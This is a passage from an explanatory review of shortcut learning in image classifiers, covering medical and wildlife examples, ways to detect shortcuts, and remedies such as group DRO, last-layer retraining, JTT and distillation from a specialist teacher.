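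Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer, often highlighted the left and right markers. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds.

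### Ink and scanners

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with ink before removing it, which can make ink a clue to cancer. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier study in which a network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when the skin beside them was marked. The network's specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared, dropped significantly.

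The shortcut can also be invisible. Yesil (2026), in *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy*, summarises a study of photoacoustic imaging, which uses light and ultrasound to show blood vessels. The images came from four scanners in two studies of artery disease. Networks identified which scanner took each image with 100% accuracy, and even scanners of the same model left distinct traces. When the scanner correlated with the patients' health, disease classifiers used it as a shortcut. Yesil expects these classifiers' accuracy to collapse at other clinics but gives no figures.

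### Animals at unfamiliar sites

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied photographs from 20 camera traps, which take pictures when an animal triggers them. Each camera stays in one place and each site has its own mix of species, so the background is a clue to the species. The researchers trained a convolutional network on photographs from ten sites, then tested it on photographs taken at the same sites on other days and at nine new sites in the same region.

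| Input | Accuracy, same sites | Accuracy, new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 91.9% | 80.4% |

Cropping removes most of the background and halves the gap, from 22 points to 11, as expected if the network relied on scenery. The remaining gap may come from background left in the crop, or from differences in lighting and cameras. This result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the pneumonia experiment, because nobody varied the link between site and species while holding everything else constant.

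Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) write in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy can fall "catastrophically" in entirely new regions, but those regions also contain species that were absent from the classifier's training data. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 photographs, along with images from the Serengeti, to test wildlife classifiers across regions.

### Small objects and objects in corners

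Cropping also makes the animal larger in the image, which can raise accuracy even if the background plays no part. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured the effects of size and position on networks trained on ImageNet, where objects fill about half of the image on average and usually sit near the centre. They cut objects out of the photographs along rectangular boxes and filled the holes with generated scenery. They then pasted the objects back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or one from another image. A ResNet-50 that scored 80.2% on the original photographs gave these results:

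| Object's share of the image | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| 14% | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 6% | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

Shrinking a centred object from 25% to 6% of the image while keeping its own background lowered accuracy by 27 points, and moving the small object to the corner lowered it by another nine. The background in these images still fits the label, so a classifier can fail in a new setting because the objects are farther away or off-centre, even if the background isn't misleading.

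Object size also changes how much the background matters. Replacing the background reduced accuracy by 17 points for large centred objects and 34 for small ones, so a background test that uses only large objects will underestimate the problem. Stronger augmentation improved accuracy for small centred objects on their own backgrounds but reduced it for objects in the corner of a random background. The exact figures depend on the artificial images, which have visible rectangular edges. Any classifier would also lose some accuracy when an object has fewer pixels.

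### Testing at a new site

An external test can reveal a problem that nobody suspected, but a drop in performance doesn't identify the cause. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original set and 0.67 on a set that extended almost a year later. A shortcut could explain the drop, but so could changes in the patients or the disease.

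A classifier can also pass an external test by using a shortcut that works at both the training and test hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, a network can gain accuracy from sex without detecting disease. Half of the networks' performance had already disappeared on outside data, and such shortcuts could explain some of the rest, so the researchers conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of COVID-19.

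### Editing the image

Like cue-conflict images, edits such as the marker swap directly test what a classifier uses, but only for features that someone already suspects. The random patches in the marker experiment control for other disturbances the edit may cause. Removing a feature may also leave the classifier's answer unchanged if other features carry the same information. For example, an X-ray without its metal token may still reveal the hospital through its contrast or compression.

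### What heat maps leave out

DeGrave and colleagues made their heat maps with a method called Expected Gradients, which gives pixel $i$ of image $x$ the value

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network's score, $x'$ is a random reference image, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend of $x'$ and $x$. A pixel gets a large value if it differs from the references and the score is sensitive to it in the blended images.

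The map shows where the influential pixels are but not which property of them matters. A bright area over the lungs could mean that the network is responding to disease or to a trace of the scanner in the same pixels. Someone also has to decide whether a highlighted region is suspicious. The COVID-19 maps often marked the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess the disease.

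Heat maps are least useful when the shortcut is spread over the whole image. In the NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues had to subtract the average over all regions before the metal tokens stood out. The resulting map highlights the tokens but hides the many other regions that contributed. The count may overstate how widespread the clues are, because each region in the network's last convolutional layer also includes information from neighbouring parts of the image.

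### Accuracy by subgroup

Splitting the test results into groups can reveal a shortcut without any outside data. In the pneumonia study, the separate AUCs for the two hospitals would have been enough to show that the pooled score was misleading.

This works only if the groups match the shortcut. Medical researchers usually compare patients by age, sex or race, which can reveal serious problems. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a review, cites chest X-ray classifiers that systematically missed disease in under-served patients, and notes that acceptable overall performance can hide such gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found demographic biases across five datasets in a model that performs as well as radiologists. But comparing men and women would not reveal that a classifier relies on metal tokens if both groups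 were equally likely to have them. Gaps between groups can also have other causes, such as less accurate labels for one group.

### Auditing the data before training

Researchers can also look for shortcuts before they train a classifier. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It gives two scores to each recorded attribute of the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph.

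Utility measures how much the attribute $A$ reveals about the label $Y$:

$$\text{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The researchers adjust the result for chance and for the number of categories.

Detectability measures how well a network can read the attribute from the image. The researchers split the set of images into several parts, train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute, and apply it to the part left out. They repeat this until every image has a prediction $\hat{A}$, then compute $\text{MI}(A;\hat{A})$. If the disease affects both the image and how predictable the attribute is, the network might infer the attribute from signs of the disease. To limit this, the researchers train a separate network for each value of the label.

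Utility is close to predictivity, the term used in earlier experiments. Detectability is only a rough measure of availability, because a network trained to find an attribute may detect one that a disease classifier would never learn.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
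|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and the original image height and width stand out on both scores, probably because they depend on the camera or clinic. The networks could detect the original dimensions even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same height and width.

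A utility of 0.05 means that an attribute and a label match about 63% of the time, if each has two equally common values and the utility is not adjusted for chance. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an easily detectable artificial mark to the images and varied how well it matched the label. They then tested the classifiers on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong label. When the mark's utility was similar to those found for the real attributes, AUC dropped by about 0.2. This estimates the worst case, since a real shortcut is rarely so easy to detect or so completely reversed.

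*Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced an earlier version of the method and tested it with planted artefacts and hundreds of trained models. This version reliably found nearly imperceptible artefacts.

The scores describe the data, so they cannot show whether a particular classifier uses an attribute. They also cannot separate shortcuts from core features, so an expert has to judge each result. Age, for example, has some utility for predicting skin cancer, but it is a genuine risk factor. The audit covers only recorded attributes, so surgical ink would appear in the table above only if someone had noted which images contained it.

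*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* avoids the need for such records by training networks that each recognise one shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If one of these networks can separate the positive images in a collection from the negative ones, the shortcut is present. The study found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that none of the networks were trained to recognise.

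### Shortcuts nobody thought to name

Some methods can suggest shortcuts that researchers had not thought to test for. In the search behind Spurious ImageNet, generated images revealed bird feeders as a cue for hummingbirds. DeGrave and colleagues trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. To discourage unnecessary changes, training penalised any difference between an original image and the same image after it had been converted and then converted back. The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as real disease would, but they also often changed the corner markers and the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the converted images the opposite label, so the changes included most of the features the classifiers used.

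A person still has to notice each change and recognise it as irrelevant to the disease. This is difficult when the change is a camera or compression trace, which people cannot see.

Shortcuts from standard medical practice are also hard to find because they can exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to detect the tube. It could pass external tests at many hospitals and still miss the condition in untreated emergency patients.

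## How can a classifier be made to use the features it would ignore?

If two features predict the same label on every training image, the images can't show which one the network should use. To make the network use the core feature, developers have to add labels for the shortcut, images in which the two features predict different labels, or an assumption about what shortcuts are like.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, show that searching more widely among the rules that fit the training data does not guarantee finding one that works on new images. A large enough network can fit the training data and still label new images in any way, so with two classes and $n$ new images there are $2^n$ possible labellings. Suppose there are two new images, both of class 1, and three classifiers label them (1, 2), (2, 1) and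 (2, 2). Any two of these classifiers disagree on at least half of the images, yet none of the three gets more than half right. The researchers prove a general version with $2n - 1$ classifiers. In real networks, architecture and training favour some labellings over others, but that same bias led the network to rely on the shortcut.

### Training on the worst group

If every training image has a label for the shortcut as well as for the class, developers can change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and CelebA, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

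$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \max_{g}\, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of image $i$, such as "waterbird on land", and $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. The rule that uses only the background performs very poorly on this objective because it misclassifies every image in two of the four Waterbirds groups. The network needs the group labels only during training.

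Changing the objective is often not enough. A network that memorises all its training images has almost no loss in any group, and then the worst-group loss and the average loss are both as low as they can be. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also made memorising harder, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images:

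| Training of ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The penalty was 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. A network under such a penalty can't fit every training example. With ERM it failed to fit many of the exceptions, and its training accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. Average accuracy fell by a few points at most with group DRO.

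Small groups still generalised worse. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a setting to tune. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

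### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a method that needs much less computation can work as well. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts with a network trained in the ordinary way, freezes its backbone, and fits a new last layer on a small set of images in which every group is equally common. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that fitting the new layer is just logistic regression on the backbone's vectors. Even for large ImageNet networks, this takes minutes on one graphics processor.

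A frozen backbone can't learn new features, so the success of DFR supports what the tests on grey backgrounds suggested, that networks trained in the ordinary way often represent the core feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a Waterbirds network's score for an image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the last layer can evidently weigh the two cues separately.

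The balanced images should be ones the network was not trained on. Reusing training images for the last layer worked considerably less well, probably because the network had already fitted the exceptions among them, so its mistakes no longer showed up on them.

There is evidence that training can suppress a feature the network doesn't use, so Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether such a feature could still be recovered. They used joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which served as the shortcut. The bottom half, the core feature, showed one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, a ResNet-20 relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Logistic regression on the network's activations could still recover the bottom half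 well for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks. When the top digit matched the label in only 95% or 99% of the training images, the bottom half could be recovered almost perfectly in all three datasets.

So suppression seems worst when the shortcut never fails in training and the core feature is much harder to learn. A few exceptions are enough to keep the core feature useful to the network, as the fading-gradient account would predict. Waterbirds and CelebA have such exceptions, but the early COVID-19 collections had none, so a network trained on them may have learned too little of the core feature for a new last layer to use.

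Networks can also discard important attributes in their later layers. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore fits the new classifier to selected features from all layers, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Tsoy and Konstantinov's layer measurements also suggest that some information is lost before the last layer, since training that layer on clean images removed most but not all of the extra error.

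### Guessing which images are the exceptions

Labelling the shortcut in every training image takes a lot of work. Two-stage methods try to avoid this by assuming that a network learns the shortcut early, so the images it misclassifies early in training are those where the shortcut predicts the wrong class.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose the simpler one, known as JTT:

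1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of steps $T$.
2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network in which each of these images counts $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

If the first network used only the background, its mistakes on Waterbirds would be exactly the 240 exceptions. Counting each of them 19 times would give 4,560 images, about as many as the 4,555 in which background and bird match, so the background would become useless as a predictor. In practice the first network also uses the bird to some extent, so it gets some exceptions right, and its mistakes include hard-to-recognise birds on matching backgrounds. It also can't be trained for too long, because a network that fits every training image makes no mistakes to collect.

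Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and colleagues published in 2020, trains both networks at the same time. It pushes the first one towards easy features by means of a special loss,

$$\ell = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is that of cross-entropy multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an image at $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual pull and an image at $p = 0.1$ only 20%, so the network mostly learns more about what it already gets right. The second network then weights each image by

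$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the first and second networks. A waterbird on land to which the first network gives a probability of 0.05 and the second 0.5 gets a weight of 0.81. A waterbird on water, at 0.99 and 0.7, gets 0.03.

On two image datasets and two text datasets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It also outperformed LfF and a method that repeatedly recomputes which examples have the highest loss, whereas JTT fixes its list once.

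These results still depend on group labels. Liu and colleagues chose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a small labelled validation set, and they call such labels essential for JTT and related methods. One reason is that JTT's average accuracy was 4.2 points lower than ERM's, and JTT with $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$ is the same as ERM. A developer who tunes for average accuracy will therefore tend to choose settings close to ordinary training and get similar results. Methods described as working "without group labels" usually lacked them only in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the other methods they reviewed also used validation data with many minority images.

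### Classifiers that have to disagree

DivDis and D-BAT, both from 2023, train several classifiers that fit the training images but make different predictions on a separate set of unlabelled images. If one classifier uses the background, another has to use a different feature. Someone then picks the best classifier, for instance with a few labelled test images.

The two methods define disagreement differently. D-BAT trains its classifiers one after another. For two classes, it adds the loss

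$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classifiers' probabilities. The sum in brackets is the chance that their answers differ, so the loss is lowest when they contradict each other on every unlabelled image. DivDis trains its classifiers together on a shared backbone. It penalises the mutual information between their answers, which is zero when one answer tells nothing about the other, and it keeps the share of each class close to that in the training data.

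Which method works depends on how often the shortcut matches the label in the unlabelled images. Suppose that every unlabelled bird stands on the wrong background. A classifier that uses the bird then always disagrees with one that uses the background, which is what D-BAT rewards. If the background is right half of the time, the two classifiers agree on half of the images, which is what DivDis rewards. Benoit and colleagues proved this for a simple two-dimensional case and found the same pattern with joined digits and photographs. A method lost up to 30 points of accuracy when the share of unlabelled images with the shortcut matching the label differed from the share that suited it best. Neither method can work if the shortcut also matches the label on all the unlabelled images.

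The backbone mattered about as much. On a version of Waterbirds without exceptions, switching from the best backbone to the next best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and a backbone's accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict how well it would do. Training more classifiers didn't help. With its second-best backbone, D-BAT had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether it trained two classifiers or five. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that someone always picks the best classifier in the set.

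A further experiment shows why it is hard to choose the architecture and the unlabelled images separately. Benoit and colleagues kept the training images fixed and changed only the unlabelled ones. They chose each unlabelled set so that the correct answer contradicted the rule one architecture preferred and was unrelated to the rule the other preferred. With one set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With the other set, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. A developer who copies the best backbone from someone else's benchmark therefore can't count on the same benefit.

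### Spreading reliance over many shortcuts

Ensembles, which combine several networks, may help for an almost opposite reason. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that an ensemble can keep its shortcuts and still do better, because it depends less on each one.

In their example, camels have brown fur and stand on sand, cows have spotted fur and stand on grass, and dogs have black fur and stand on a floor. One network uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. Shown a brown dog on grass, the first gives scores of 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for cow, and the second gives 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for camel. Both networks misclassify the dog, but averaging their scores gives the right answer, with 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel.

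In the theory behind this, each network has two core features and three shortcuts, all of equal weight. At test time, each shortcut has some chance of pointing to a given wrong class. If that chance is 30%, all three of a network's shortcuts point to that class 2.7% of the time and outweigh its core features. An ensemble of two networks with no features in common predicts that class only if at least five of its six shortcuts point to it, which happens about 1.1% of the time.

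To test the idea, Lin and colleagues added 32 patches of colour to images of handwritten digits, each of which predicted the digit perfectly in training. When each patch had a 70% chance of taking a random colour at test time, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. At 90%, the ensemble's advantage fell to less than three percentage points. With a single patch, the ensemble gained little because both networks had learned the same shortcut.

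The same explanation may apply to CLIP. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3% but lowered its average accuracy on five other test sets from 58.1% to 53.8%. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gave 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% on the other five, and the averaged network correctly classified some images that both original networks got wrong. The fine-tuned network was overconfident on unfamiliar images and could outweigh the network from before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning methods that reduce overconfidence raised the averaged network's accuracy on the other five test sets to 64.9%. This case is less certain than that of the coloured patches because the evidence that the two networks use different features consists of heat maps.

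Ensembles depend on the shortcuts failing independently. If a new hospital changes the scanner, the markers and the patient population all at once, several shortcuts may lead to the same wrong answer.

### Remove one shortcut and another grows

Most remedies were developed on datasets with one known shortcut, such as Waterbirds. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied what happens when there are two. Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car on a background with another object beside it. The classifier must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow. Only 0.25% of the training images have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

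The table shows how many points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost when one or both of the shortcuts pointed to the wrong class:

| Training | Shortcuts with labels | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DFR | both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
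| DFR | background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Labelling one shortcut reduced reliance on it but increased reliance on the other. This happened because, within a group such as "urban car on a country background", the object still matches the car 95% of the time, so a network that can no longer use the background can switch to the object. When both shortcuts had labels, DFR recovered much less than group DRO, perhaps because there were too few training images in which neither the background nor the object matched the car for the backbone to learn the cars well.

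JTT had the same problem, and the number of passes in its first stage determined which shortcut grew. After one pass of ordinary training, the network followed the background on 83% of the balanced validation images and the object on 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The images that a network gets wrong after one pass therefore mainly reveal its reliance on the background. With one pass, JTT lost 8.1 points when the background was wrong and 13.3 when the object was wrong. With two passes, it lost 23.3 points when the background was wrong and 5.3 when the object was wrong.

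ImageNet contained a shortcut that nobody had reported. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a factory. When Li and colleagues put a transparent watermark on every validation image, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across a range of networks was 10.7 points. CLIP's accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points when a watermark was present, and its web-scale training data also contains watermarked pictures of cartons.

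Changing the training images to remove one ImageNet shortcut sometimes strengthened another. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures or backgrounds raised the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. This is weak evidence, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so six points is three images. Some large pre-trained networks show a clearer trade-off. With a new last layer, SWAG, a transformer pre-trained on 3.6 billion images, lost 20 points of accuracy on artistic renditions, while the same architecture trained on ImageNet lost 50. But replacing the background lowered SWAG's accuracy by 10.4 points and the ImageNet-trained network's by only 5.4. Fine-tuning all of SWAG reduced its background drop to 4.4 points, so the way developers adapt a network can matter as much as its pre-training.

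Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, assumes that the developer knows what kinds of shortcut exist but has no labels for them. It alters the images to disrupt one shortcut at a time and trains a separate last layer for each alteration. Another small classifier predicts which alteration a test image resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the losses fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The alterations disrupt exactly the cues that the test varies, so the method might do much worse on a shortcut the developer didn't know about.

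### A teacher that never saw the shortcut

Medical researchers may not know every shortcut, but they may be able to collect a small, carefully checked set of images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) trains a "specialist teacher" network on such a set. A second network, the student, then learns from a large, flawed dataset while imitating the teacher.

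Both networks have a small classifier attached to each of several layers. The student minimises its ordinary cross-entropy plus

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_i^S \,\|\, q_i^T\big)$$

where $p_i^S$ and $q_i^T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at layer $i$, $\alpha_i$ sets the weight of that layer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the probabilities are. A student that becomes much more confident than the teacher in an early layer, because it has found an easy shortcut there, pays for it.

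The researchers added a small white square or faint noise to chest X-rays and skin photographs, so that the mark matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The teacher learned from a fifth of the original images, without marks. The table shows the difference in the share of positive cases detected between images where the mark fits the label and images where it conflicts (0 is ideal):

| Training of ResNet-18 | X-rays, square | X-rays, noise | Skin, square | Skin, noise |
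|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| ERM | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Group DRO | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| JTT | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Specialist teacher | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The improvement over ERM is large, but the comparison with the other remedies isn't quite fair. Boland and colleagues used the inventors' recommended settings for group DRO and JTT without tuning them for these images, although both methods are sensitive to their settings. They also left out last-layer retraining, which could have used the same clean images.

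Still, imitating the teacher's inner layers seems to matter. In a test where the mark always matched the diagnosis, the difference for the square on X-rays was 0.66 when the student imitated only the teacher's final answer, and 0.08 when it also imitated five inner layers. On X-rays from another institution, the student's AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.55 for ERM and 0.74 for a network trained on clean images. The student also beat group DRO and JTT when the training images contained two shortcuts.

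The teacher's images need not be perfect. A square in random positions did little harm even when it appeared in 15% of the teacher's positive images, but noise or a square in a fixed position made the student less accurate when it appeared in just 5%. It therefore makes sense to check the images for the most obvious marks first. Nearly all the shortcuts in these experiments were artificial and all the networks were convolutional, so the method still needs testing on real shortcuts, such as scanner traces, and on transformers.

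### Why the newest rankings disagree

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show no clear winner, partly because they give the methods different information. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every network by worst-group accuracy, even for methods meant to work without group labels. Its own method, SCER, ranks first on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that its method has the best worst-group accuracy among those that use no group labels, and that it also outperforms JTT. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all, which is the more useful way to read such rankings. JTT and last-layer retraining need them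 only in validation.

A good benchmark score may also not hold up when the test data changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the minority groups between training and testing, for example by altering the mix of bird species. Most methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a method called PDE fell by about 34.7%, though it had slightly outscored the paper's own method on the usual test. Group labels protect against a change in how common each group is, but the images within a group can also change.

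### Which remedy for which shortcut?

The choice depends mainly on what the developer knows about the shortcut and can add to the data:

| What the developer has | Suitable remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut labels for all training images | Group DRO with strong regularisation | an unlabelled shortcut takes over |
| Shortcut labels for a small set | Last-layer retraining, or JTT tuned on that set | the backbone may have lost the core feature, or JTT may miss the exceptions |
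| A list of likely shortcuts, no labels | Alterations that disrupt each one, as in Last Layer Ensemble | the list is incomplete |
| A small set of checked images | Specialist teacher | an obvious mark slips through |
| Unlabelled images where the shortcut often fails | DivDis or D-BAT | the method doesn't suit that mix of images |
| None of these | Ensembles, margin-control losses or a generative classifier | the assumption behind the method is wrong |

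A developer in the situation described in the last row would probably do best to find the shortcut and label a few hundred images, since a small labelled set was enough for JTT to close most of the gap to group DRO. If the shortcut matches the label in every training image, collecting exceptions and retraining the whole network is safer than replacing only its last layer.
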